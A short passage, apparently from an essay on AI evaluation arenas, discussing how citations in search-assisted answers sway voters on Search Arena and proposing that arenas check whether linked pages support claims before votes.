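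Citations can make reputation matter again. A link to a medical journal lends an answer some of the journal's authority, whether or not the article supports the claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes on Search Arena, and in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, random links raised participants' trust. These results make it likely that some voters reward the appearance of research.

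Citations are easier to correct for than most of the other features, because it's possible to check whether a page supports a claim. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model do this after people had voted. An arena could do the same before the vote and label the links that don't support their claims. Voters would then have to rely less on how well sourced an answer looks.
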